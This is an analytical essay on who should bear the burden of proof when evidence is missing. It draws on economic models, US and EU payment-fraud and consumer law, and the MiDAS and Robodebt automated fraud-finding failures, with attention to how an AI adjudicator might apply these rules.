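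The customer wins in both cases under a 50% standard, but the second result is sensitive to the starting probability. If 60 of every 100 complaints are false, the adjudicator starts at 60%. The bank's silence then lowers the probability that the complaint is false to 13% when 90% of logs survive, but only to 51% when 30% do, so in the second case the bank wins without producing any evidence. The calculation also assumes that the bank looks for the log. If 90% of logs survive but staff search for only half of them, silence lowers the original 50% to about 35%, not 9%.

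Economists long modelled costly evidence and missing evidence separately. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both as a cost that only the sender knows, which is infinite when the evidence is missing. It also shows that a positive cost does not always prevent full disclosure, for instance when very bad outcomes are so common that silence makes the sender look very bad. An adjudicator therefore cannot assume that a bank was right to stay silent just because retrieving the log would have cost something.

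A party can also hide unfavorable evidence by sending a lot of favorable evidence. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) examines a sender who can leave out data without the receiver knowing how much there was. It finds that the sender does well by making a somewhat inflated claim and supplying enough selected data to resemble what a true claim would produce. For example, a bank could send records of twenty ordinary logins and omit the strange one. An adjudicator that treated the twenty as a complete history would be worse off than one that had received nothing.

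Shavell (1989), in *Optimal Sanctions and the Incentive to Provide Evidence to Legal Tribunals*, examines how severely a tribunal should penalize a party for failing to provide evidence. If the tribunal knows that a party has the evidence, it can threaten a penalty worse than any outcome the evidence could bring, and the party will produce the evidence. Nobody is penalized, because everyone can comply. If some parties lack the evidence, they will be penalized anyway, and the threat may discourage useful activities that leave poor records.

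A hypothetical example illustrates the compromise in Shavell's model. Suppose a tribunal fines firms for pollution, 80% of firms can prove how much harm they did, and the fine for silence is $1,000. The tribunal can charge firms that prove $600 of harm only $500. Firms that did $600 of harm then pay $600 on average, because 80% pay $500 and the 20% without proof pay $1,000. Firms that did more than $1,000 of harm stay silent and pay too little. Firms that did less than $200 of harm pay too much on average, even if the tribunal charges nothing to those that can prove it. Raising the fine for silence reduces the underpayment but increases the overpayment, so the best fine is somewhere between zero and the greatest possible harm.

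The $900 dispute allows less room for adjustment. A bank that holds a damaging log loses $900 whether it sends the log or stays silent, so a default decision gives the bank no reason to send it. This doesn't matter to the customer, who gets her refund either way. The rule instead puts at risk the shareholders and other customers of a bank that cannot find a log proving a claim false.

### A second file that only one side may have

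*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) combines these ideas in a model of a dispute about carelessness. The evidence comes in two files. Both sides always have the first, which covers the basic facts. The claimant and the defendant each have their own probability of holding the second, and neither the court nor the opponent knows whether a party has it. In a bank dispute, the first file might be the complaint and the account statement, and the second might be the logs.

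Suppose the aim is deterrence, measured as the gap between a careless defendant's chance of having to pay and a careful one's. To make that gap as wide as possible, the court should rule for the claimant whenever the evidence is more likely to arise after carelessness than after care. If the second file is missing, the court should count the fact that nobody produced it as part of that evidence.

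In the numerical example, a first file called "be" means the complete evidence is either b, which favours the defendant, or e, which favours the claimant. Outcome b occurs in 22.2% of cases where the defendant was careful and 4.2% where he was careless. Outcome e occurs in 19.0% of careful cases and 33.0% of careless ones. The first file therefore appears in 41.2% of careful cases and 37.2% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio of careless to careful is 0.903, which favours the defendant because it is below 1.

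If the two sides are equally likely to have the second file, silence does not change the ratio, because the defendant might be hiding outcome e but the claimant might just as well be hiding outcome b. The claimant then has to produce the second file or lose.

Now suppose the defendant has the second file 80% of the time and the claimant has it 60% of the time. If the outcome is b, the defendant wants to reveal it, so the court sees nothing only in the 20% of cases where he lacks the file. If the outcome is e, the claimant wants to reveal it, and the court sees nothing in 40% of cases. Silence is therefore evidence of e. "be" and silence occur together in 0.4 × 33.0% + 0.2 × 4.2% of cases, or about 14%, if the defendant was careless, and in 0.4 × 19.0% + 0.2 × 22.2%, or about 12%, if he was careful. Demougin and Fluet report a ratio of 1.153 between these probabilities, while the rounded figures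 they print give about 1.17. Both ratios are above 1, so the defendant now has to produce the second file or lose.

The full results cover three possible first files. A figure above 1 means the court should rule for the claimant if it receives nothing more.

| Chance of having the second file | File "af" | File "be" | File "cd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both sides | 1.718 | 0.903 | 0.969 |
| Claimant 0.8, defendant 0.6 | 0.953 | 0.650 | 0.969 |
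| Defendant 0.8, claimant 0.6 | 3.104 | 1.153 | 0.969 |

Access also changes who should bear the burden for "af", this time when the claimant is better informed. It makes no difference for "cd", because nothing in the second file could reverse the result. An adjudicator should therefore check whether a missing record could change the outcome before requiring anyone to produce it.

In Demougin and Fluet's model, the court starts by assuming that the defendant is equally likely to have been careful or careless, and ignores how often defendants of that kind are careless. If it used that information, a surgeon in a careful profession could escape liability on evidence that would make someone else liable, and would have less reason to take care. Ignoring it means the court no longer minimises its actual number of mistakes. An AI adjudicator that followed this model would ignore the estimate that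 40 in 100 complainants are truthful, so an assumption about honesty would not decide a case with no evidence.

The model does not fit the bank customer's case perfectly. It concerns a defendant who chose whether to be careful, but a thief who is not part of the dispute probably took her $900. The reasoning about silence still applies to the bank, but the argument about deterrence applies only to the extent that better security could have stopped the theft.

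### Announcing the ruling before the evidence is complete

A court that reasons well about silence can still settle on the wrong rule, because the parties act on what they expect it to do. Suppose again that the first file is "be" and the defendant is better informed. If he expects to lose without the second file, he produces it whenever it helps him, so his silence is evidence against him and the court is right to rule against him. If he expects to win without it, he has no reason to spend money producing it. His silence is then weak evidence, and the court is right to rule for him because the first file alone slightly favours him. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, but only the first gives the better result. Demougin and Fluet find that this problem is general when both sides are very likely to have the second file.

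A law or a higher court's ruling can fix the burden in advance for a class of cases, but this remedy is crude because the best assignment depends on details that only the trial court sees. Alternatively, the judge can read the first file and then announce how he will rule if he receives nothing more. Each side then knows whether it will lose if it submits nothing further, and the judge no longer has to guess what each side expected. German judges give parties hints of this kind.

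Demougin and Fluet prove that if the announcement is binding, the only stable outcome is the best assignment. If it isn't, the result still holds as long as the parties believe credible announcements, and the judge has no reason to mislead them.

The gain can be small. In the "be" case, with the defendant's access at 0.8 and the claimant's at 0.6, their figures imply that a judge who starts at even odds will be right about 66% of the time after announcing that the defendant will lose without more evidence, and about 63% of the time after announcing the opposite. Even a judge who always saw the second file would be right only about 70% of the time, because the evidence is imperfect.

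An announcement or a specific request also makes silence easier to interpret. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies a decision-maker who depends on a biased party for test results. If nobody asked for a test, the decision-maker cannot tell whether the party has no result or is withholding a bad one. The paper's motivating case is liver transplants in the United States, where hospitals promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it.

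When a party could gain from that kind of manipulation, the best policy is to ask for more evidence after a report that favours the party's preferred outcome. For example, a bank that volunteers a log showing a familiar device might have to send the location log too. An adjudicator relying on intuition would probably stop looking after the first log.

### How much the assumptions matter

The results in Shavell, Demougin and Fluet, and Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez depend on the assumption that parties can hide evidence but not fabricate it. But a customer can fake a screenshot, and a bank could alter a log that only it controls. In the earlier example with even starting odds and 90% of logs surviving, a confirming log proved that the customer had authorised the payment. If the bank forged one in half of the unauthorised cases, the same log would raise the probability of authorisation only to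 about 64%. A burden of production also gives whoever bears it more reason to forge evidence, so it works best when someone else can check the record.

The adjudicator also needs to estimate how likely each side is to have the missing file. In the "be" example, with the claimant's access at 0.6, the burden moves to the defendant once his access exceeds about 0.69. If his true access is 0.8, an estimate that is 0.12 too low would leave the burden on the claimant. But if the claimant has almost no access, the threshold falls to about 0.22, so a rough estimate is enough in disputes like the customer's, where access is very unequal. Past responses are a poor basis for that estimate, because a bank that often withholds its logs looks like one that often lacks them.

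The cost of submitting evidence must also be small relative to the amount in dispute. A bank might spend $20 retrieving a log to save $900, but a marketplace won't spend $20 to resist a $15 refund, even if its tracking data would prove that the parcel arrived. Its failure to submit evidence is then almost no indication of whether the parcel arrived, and putting the burden on it amounts to a policy of paying small claims. That policy may be sensible, but it will attract false claims. Demougin and Fluet acknowledge that costs would favour putting the burden on the party that can provide evidence more cheaply and could also encourage more suits. They doubt that a reasonably simple general rule would cover both effects.

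### Incentives to create and keep records

Demougin and Fluet take each side's access to the second file as given. In practice, a record holder decides what to record and how long to keep it, partly in response to who bears the burden of proof.

Parisi, Pi and Guerra (2022), in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, illustrate this with a driver deciding whether to buy a $1,000 dashboard camera, where an accident would cause $10,000 of damage. If the injured person has the burden and can demand the footage, the camera lowers a careful driver's chance of paying from 20% to 10%, which is worth $1,000. But it raises a careless driver's chance from 40% to 80%, which costs $4,000 on top of the price, so the driver does not buy it. If the driver has the burden and can keep the footage private, the camera lowers a careful driver's chance of paying from 50% to 20%, which is worth $3,000,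 and can never hurt him, so he buys it.

In the two mixed cases, Parisi and colleagues find the driver indifferent to buying a camera. Their arithmetic omits their assumed 50% chance that the driver was careful. Including it halves the benefits and the legal risks but not the price of the camera, so the driver would not buy one in either case. Their general point still holds, because a burden on the record holder encourages recording and compulsory disclosure discourages it. But in this example, shifting the burden while also demanding the footage is no longer enough to make the driver buy a camera.

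An adjudicator would probably want that combination for a bank, so it may also need a direct duty to keep logs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which is about AI developers and not disputes, makes a similar case for compulsory documentation, arguing that without it, companies in safety-critical fields have a reason to suppress records of danger that could later implicate them. Parisi and colleagues accept that a mandate is the simplest solution but warn that new technology soon makes any list of required records outdated.

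Without such a duty, an adjudicator that correctly applies Bayes' rule to missing evidence can reward a bank for deleting evidence. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 complaints are false, and we again assume that only authorised payments leave a confirming log. If 90% of those logs survive, the bank sends 54 and wins those cases. The other 46 files are empty, the probability of authorisation in each is 13%, and the bank pays $41,400 in refunds. If the bank deletes logs sooner, so that only 30% survive, it sends 18. The probability of authorisation in each of the 82 empty files is then 51%, so the bank wins all 100 complaints, including the 40 truthful ones, and pays nothing.

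A rule that the bank always loses without a log reverses the incentive. The bank would pay 46 refunds with good records and 82 with poor ones, so early deletion would cost it an extra $32,400. In this example, the adjudicator could get the same effect by assuming that 90% of logs survive, as they would at a well-run bank, regardless of how many this bank keeps. Either way, a bank that lost its logs through no fault of its own would also pay 82 refunds, including 42 to customers who had authorised the payment.

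## How do consumer-protection laws shift the burden?

Legislatures can set the burden of proof in advance for a whole class of disputes. Consumer law does this for payments, credit reports, faulty goods and dangerous products, and it usually puts most of the burden on the business. The laws differ in what the consumer must show first, which records count as proof, and what happens if the business produces no evidence. Human judges decided all the court cases below, though many of the cases depended on logs from ordinary banking software.

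### American debit and credit cards

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards, cash machines and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. In any lawsuit over a consumer's liability for an allegedly unauthorised transfer, section 1693g(b) requires the bank to show that she authorised it. If the bank fails, it can still hold her liable for part of the loss, but only by proving the facts that make her liable, such as a late report of a stolen card, and that it gave her the notices the Act requires. If the file contains no evidence, as in the $900 dispute, the bank should therefore lose.

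Most disputes never reach a court, so the Act also regulates the bank's own investigation. After the bank sends a statement, the customer has 60 days to identify her account and explain why she thinks the statement contains an error. She does not have to send evidence. Section 1693f counts an unauthorised transfer as an error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or generally 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime. If it decides against her, it must explain its findings and, on request, send copies of the documents it relied on.

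A bank that doesn't credit the account in time can owe triple damages if it also fails to investigate in good faith or has no reasonable basis for its decision. An AI adjudicator that refused claims whenever the bank's logs were missing could therefore cost the bank more than the disputed money. The customer's right to copies covers only the documents behind the decision. If the bank relied on a passcode log and never opened the location log, it doesn't have to send her the location log.

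Section 1643(b) of the Truth in Lending Act has a similar rule for credit cards, but it applies when the card issuer sues to make the cardholder pay. A credit card customer who disputes a charge still has her money, so the issuer has to pursue her, whereas a debit card customer has already lost hers and has to pursue the bank. As OpenJurist's *15 USC 1643* sets out, the cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and only if the issuer told her that she could be liable and how to report a lost card. An issuer that cannot prove it sent those notices cannot collect even the $50, so it needs records of the notices as well as of the payment.

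Under the official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act, a card issuer may not refuse a claim of unauthorised use solely because the cardholder declines to sign an affidavit or file a police report. But if the issuer knows of no other facts that confirm unauthorised use, the cardholder's failure to supply information can justify ending the investigation. The cardholder may therefore need to make something like an initial showing during that investigation, even though the issuer would bear the burden of persuasion in court.

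Both Acts protect people against payments that someone else made without authority. If a caller tricks a bank customer into revealing her passcode and then sends the money himself, US regulators treat the transfer as unauthorised. If he persuades her to send it, she has authorised it and has no right to a refund under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

### Why a payment record may not be enough in Europe

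Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment by checking the card, PIN or other credentials, that it recorded the payment accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, the record of the payment is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the customer authorised it, committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank needs supporting evidence to prove fraud or gross negligence.

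The word "necessarily" rules out a policy of always deciding for the bank when the correct PIN was used, but a court can still find a PIN record convincing on particular facts. The directive also doesn't state directly who loses if the bank proves authentication but authorisation remains in doubt.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final compromise text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, requires the bank to prove that the payment "was authorised" (Article 55). The article also governs how the bank reaches its decision, which is the part an AI adjudicator would draft. Before concluding that the customer authorised the payment or was at fault, the bank must invite her to explain what happened and take her answer into account. It cannot decide against her solely because she doesn't reply, or expect information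 that a customer like her could not reasonably have.

A bank that produces no evidence therefore loses the issue, but a customer does not automatically lose by staying silent. An AI adjudicator that closed a complaint after the customer did not answer an email would break this rule unless it had other evidence against the customer.

The regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so late 2028 is the earliest realistic date. The article numbers here come from the April text and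 could change on publication.

### Disputed cash-machine withdrawals in Britain and Germany

A British case from before the EU rules shows how much weight a court could give a bank's records. John Munden, a police officer, complained to the Halifax building society in 1992 about withdrawals of £460 that he said he had not made. Halifax maintained that its systems were secure, and magistrates convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. An appeal court acquitted him in 1996, after Halifax refused to let a defence expert examine its computers. The prosecution had the burden of proof, at the high criminal standard, but the magistrates in effect accepted Halifax's assurance in place of evidence that anyone could test.

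In *Job v Halifax* (2009), Alain Job sued his bank, Halifax, over £2,100 withdrawn from cash machines. Halifax relied on computer records indicating that the machines had read the chip on his card and received the right PIN. It could no longer produce the card or the full electronic records, but the judge still found it more likely than not that someone had used the genuine card and PIN, and Job lost. Britain brought the EU payment rules into force later that year and has kept their main provisions since leaving the EU.

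German courts use *Anscheinsbeweis*, or proof by first appearance, which lets a judge infer the usual cause when events follow a typical pattern. When a bank relies on this inference against a customer, the customer can defeat it by proving facts that make a different cause a serious possibility. The bank must then prove its case in full. The burden of persuasion stays with the bank, but in practice the customer has to produce evidence.

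In 2004, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that if a thief withdraws cash with the right PIN soon after stealing a bank card, a court can generally infer that the owner wrote the PIN on the card or kept the two together. That counted as gross negligence, so the owner bore the loss. The court thought it plausible that a thief had watched the owner enter the PIN only if she had entered it shortly before the theft.

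The court narrowed the inference in a 2011 case about roughly €3,000 of credit card withdrawals. It held that the inference requires use of the original card, which the bank must prove. If someone used a copy, entry of the correct PIN is weak evidence of where the owner kept her PIN.

In a 2016 case about a €235,000 online transfer, the court held that under the EU rules a bank can still use this kind of inference to show that the customer authorised a payment. The bank must first prove that its security system was practically impossible to defeat at the time and worked properly for the disputed payment. The customer can undermine the inference without proving exactly how an attacker got in. The court refused to infer gross negligence merely from the misuse of online banking, because such attacks have no single typical cause.

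Security research supports the later German caution. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch et al., 2010) showed that a thief could use a stolen card in a shop without knowing the PIN, while the terminal recorded a correct PIN. That attack did not work at cash machines. *Chip and Skim* (Bond et al., 2012) then showed that some cash machines generated predictable numbers where the security design needed unpredictable ones. A criminal with brief access to a card could collect codes from its chip and use them later, and the bank's records could make the withdrawal look like use of the original card. Neither paper shows how often these attacks happened. But a judge in 2009 had little reason to suspect either one, and an AI adjudicator cannot detect them from a "PIN verified" log entry alone.

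### Who holds the money during the dispute

Placing the burden of persuasion on the bank does little for a customer who must sue over a small sum to benefit from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) describes a customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online. A fraudster posing as a buyer sent her a link to a copy of the bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the fraudster took about €700. She told the bank the next day. The bank refused a refund because it said she had been grossly negligent with her credentials.

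The court ruled on 15 October 2026 that the bank had to refund the customer before trying to recover the money. Under the current directive, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of it, if the customer reported it without undue delay. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the national authority. A bank that believes the customer was grossly negligent can try to recover the money after the refund, but it has to prove the negligence.

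The court reasoned that if a bank could refuse a refund at the start, the customer would have to bring the case and bear its cost and inconvenience. Katarzyna Holik-Zachwieja (2026) argues in *To nie koniec sporów między płatnikami a bankami*, published in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, that Polish banks had refused refunds in this way for years, contrary to Polish law. In an earlier opinion, summarised in CMS's *Unauthorised Transactions and Immediate Refunds*, the court's Advocate General said that national legislatures cannot give banks more exceptions.

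The new regulation removes part of this protection. Article 56 of the April text lets a bank postpone the refund if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud or gross negligence. For gross negligence, it must give the customer those reasons in writing. Within 15 business days it must then refund her, or justify its refusal and tell her where she can complain. The bank still has the burden of proof, but the customer would again have to start the next stage of the dispute without her money. Negotiators settled this text six months before the ruling. Once the regulation applies, a bank in the same position as the one in the Polish case could lawfully wait.

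An AI adjudicator's draft finding of possible gross negligence could delay the refund under the regulation, but not under the current directive. The quality of the adjudicator's reasons for suspicion will therefore matter more.

### Callers who pretend to be the bank

Article 59 of the new regulation extends refunds to some payments that the customer did authorise. It covers a consumer who sends money because a fraudster pretended to be her bank and used a channel attributed to it, such as a text that appears under the bank's name. She must tell the bank without undue delay after discovering the fraud and report it to the police. Within 15 business days of receiving both her notice and the police report, the bank must refund the full amount or explain why it suspects her of fraud or gross negligence. The bank has the burden of proving either one.

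Article 59 does not state who must prove that the caller posed as the bank. Under the ordinary rule the consumer must prove it, and she often holds the relevant records. The Portugal Brief points out that the protection does not cover fraud by someone who poses as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. An adjudicator therefore has to establish whom the fraudster impersonated before it can tell which burden rule applies.

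### Faulty goods, credit reports and dangerous products

Under the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods, a seller is liable for defects that existed at delivery. Buyers often cannot show when a defect began, so the directive presumes that any defect that appears within one year existed at delivery. Countries may extend this period to two years, as France and Spain have done for new goods. The buyer still has to prove the defect and when it appeared. The seller can rebut the presumption by proving that the defect arose later, for example through misuse. The presumption does not apply where it would make no sense for that kind of product or defect.

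The Court of Justice applied an earlier six-month version of this rule in *Faber* (2015). A Dutch buyer's second-hand car caught fire about four months after she received it and was scrapped before an expert could examine it. The court held that such a buyer must prove that the goods were not as they should be, but need not prove the cause. If the cause remains unknown, the seller loses. The presumption rests on the experience that goods failing early were often faulty when sold. It does not depend on the seller having special access to the evidence, since the buyer has the car.

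A companion directive on digital content adds a duty for the consumer to cooperate in checking whether her own device caused the problem. The supplier generally has the burden of proof for the first year after a single purchase, such as a download, but the burden moves to the consumer if she refuses to cooperate after a clear warning. This is a sensible model for disputes in which each side controls part of the evidence.

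Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer who disputes an entry in her credit report does not have to prove that it is false. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete the entry if it is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. The bureau can end the investigation if it reasonably finds the dispute frivolous, for instance because the consumer gave too little information to investigate. Deleting an entry does not cancel the debt, so the lender can still try to prove the debt in court.

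This rule depends on what counts as verification. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a bank reported that Linda Johnson was jointly responsible for a credit card account, but she said she had only been allowed to use her husband's card. The bank had not kept the original application, and its staff confirmed the entry by checking it against the bank's own computer system. A federal appeals court upheld a $90,300 jury verdict for Johnson, reasoning that a proper investigation could have led the bank to report that it could not verify her status. An AI adjudicator could repeat the bank's mistake by treating a copy of a database entry as independent evidence that the entry is correct.

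The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption, and the injured person still has to prove the damage and the causal link, though other presumptions may help with causation.

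A claimant has to show only that her claim is plausible to obtain the company's files, so she can see them before she has to prove what is in them. This avoids some of the difficulty that Mr Efobi faced against Royal Mail. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, which protects a manufacturer that has nothing relevant to disclose. However, the duty can discourage record-keeping, as compulsory disclosure can in the dashboard camera example.

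### Carelessness, late reports and suspected fraud

The main limit on these protections is the consumer's own conduct, but EU and American law treat the same carelessness very differently. The preamble to the current EU payments directive describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, beyond ordinary negligence, such as keeping a PIN beside the card in a form that a thief could easily recognise. A European customer who does that can bear the whole loss. Under American regulators' official commentary, even writing the PIN on a debit card does not increase the customer's liability.

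The table shows the most that a customer can lose after someone steals her card.

| What the customer did | US debit card | US credit card | EU payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the theft promptly | $50 | $50 | €50 |
| Kept the PIN with the card but reported promptly | $50 | $50 | Everything, if the bank proves gross negligence |
| Reported more than two business days after learning of the theft | $500 | $50 | €50, unless the delay was intentional or grossly negligent |
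| Ignored the withdrawals on her statement for more than 60 days | Also any later losses that a timely report would have prevented | $50 | €50, unless the delay was intentional or grossly negligent |
| Made the withdrawals herself | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The American debit card rule mostly penalises customers for delay, which a bank can usually prove from the date the customer called. The European rule penalises them for gross carelessness, which requires evidence of what happened in the customer's home or handbag. A European bank therefore has more reason to rely on inferences like the one in the 2004 German case, and an AI adjudicator applying the European rule has to make a harder judgment from weaker evidence.

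Delay in reporting also matters in Europe. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025), a man with a gold deposit account disputed daily withdrawals made over about two months with a new card. The court held that a customer who knows of an unauthorised payment loses the right to a refund if he intentionally or through gross negligence delays reporting it, even if he reports it within the 13-month time limit. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that when there is a series of withdrawals, the customer loses the refund only for those he delayed reporting in this way. An adjudicator should therefore decide each withdrawal separately.

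Suspected fraud is a more powerful exception because it lets the bank keep the money before proving anything. The current directive limits this by requiring the bank to report its grounds to a public authority, which should discourage it from alleging fraud routinely. Under the new regulation, the bank has to report only if it concludes that the customer acted fraudulently, so a regulator would no longer have a report to check when the bank merely suspects fraud.

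### Objections about care and cost

Banks object that these rules can make them pay for events outside their control. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2512110023*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticises Article 59 because it ["places risks on PSPs that they cannot control"](*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2512110023*).

"PSPs" are payment service providers such as banks. A bank cannot stop a stranger from calling its customers, and a faked caller number travels over a telephone company's network. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring telephone and internet companies to act against impersonation. Banks also have some control, since they can delay an unusual transfer or warn the customer before she confirms it.

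Another objection concerns *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Customers who expect a refund may check suspicious messages less closely, and dishonest customers may dispute payments they made. The $50 and €50 shares, the reporting deadlines and the police report all give customers some reason to be careful or honest, but they are poorly targeted. A $50 share is most of a $60 loss but only 1% of a $5,000 one, and filing a police report takes as long for honest customers as for dishonest ones.

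Refunds also cost other customers money if the bank recovers them through fees or lower interest. In a hypothetical bank where one customer in 1,000 disputes a $900 payment each year, refunding every disputed payment would cost 90 cents per customer a year. If the policy tripled the number of disputes, the cost would rise to $2.70. Whether that is a fair price for protecting truthful victims depends largely on how many of the extra claims are false, which this example does not estimate.

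Moral hazard affects banks as well. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that American banks had good reason to secure their systems because they had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers in practice had to prove the bank wrong, which Anderson thought made banks careless. By his account, American banks suffered less fraud while spending less on security. The comparison cannot isolate the burden of proof from other differences between the countries, but the mechanism is plausible because only the bank can improve its cash-machine network.

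Customers can still bear most fraud losses even when the rules formally favour them. In Ireland, where the current EU directive applies, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Those figures do not show how much of the customers' losses came from payments they were deceived into authorising and how much from refunds that banks owed but refused.

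## What happened when automated fraud systems put the burden on the accused?

Software that applies a rule can also shift the burden of proof in practice. Between 2013 and 2025, agencies in Michigan, Australia and the UK, along with Bank of America, used automated systems to flag people on public benefits as possible fraudsters or as owing money back, and those people then had to prove otherwise.

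The systems were mostly simple software that applied fixed rules or compared two databases, and in the British case staff made the decisions. None was an AI adjudicator, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a language model would be wrong. But an agency could set the same deadlines and treat silence the same way with any system.

### Michigan's fraud findings by default

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor turned into code.

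When the wages an employer reported did not match the benefits a person had claimed, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If she missed the deadline, the agency found that she had knowingly misled it. The software could not assess intent, and certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

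Many people did not know they had been accused of fraud. According to an earlier opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS looked back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits, sometimes through online accounts they no longer used. The form did not warn them that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. A consulting firm had advised the agency to make clear that a reply was required, and to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended.

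Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, which triggered a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and later admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency demanded $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

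An early state review of 22,427 cases decided by computer alone found an error rate of 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final review covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to, and could still owe it, but had not intended fraud.

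The lower figure suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. That figure was still very high, perhaps because staff could apply the same logic trees as the software. The data were also poor. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed.

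The agency's practice of spreading wages evenly over a whole quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the review up to May of that year. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as though she earned $600 in every week, including the seven in which she reported no work.

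The employer held the records of which weeks the claimant had worked. During the review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. In those cases the evidence was no better than before, but the claimant now won because the agency had changed the burden-of-proof default.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the US Department of Labor told the agency the following month that an automated system may not make a fraud finding, which requires a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email, obtain wage records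 it could match to particular weeks, and wait for the result of an appeal before collecting money.

Compensation took much longer. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, but a court did not give final approval to a further $20 million settlement until January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The claimants' lawyers say more than 3,000 people shared that settlement (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). In a separate lawsuit, two agency supervisors escaped liability because a federal appeals court ruled that the four remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Sutton, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

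### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia made a similar averaging error nationally, in a programme now known as Robodebt. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported with tax office data, and an officer reviewed the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year. From 2015 the agency began asking recipients to explain the difference themselves. Services Australia, as the agency is now called, acknowledges that when they did not, it calculated some debts from averaged tax office income.

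Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and received benefits until June, truthfully reporting no income. Dividing his annual income by 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so he appears to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight for six months. Averaging is accurate for people with a steady salary, but the agency applied it to people who moved on and off benefits, and they rarely have one.

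Letters in the early online version gave recipients 21 days to respond. If they did not, the agency could calculate the debt from their averaged income and add a 10% recovery fee. To dispute the debt, they often needed old payslips or bank statements, and the agency refused to review some debts without them, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Many did not know about the debt because they had moved house or had no reason to check a government inbox.

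*Accountability and justice* reports that the agency raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. An error rate is harder to state. The objection was to the whole method, and in November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that an average alone could not establish a debt. The agency had in effect required people to answer a claim for which it had not made an initial showing.

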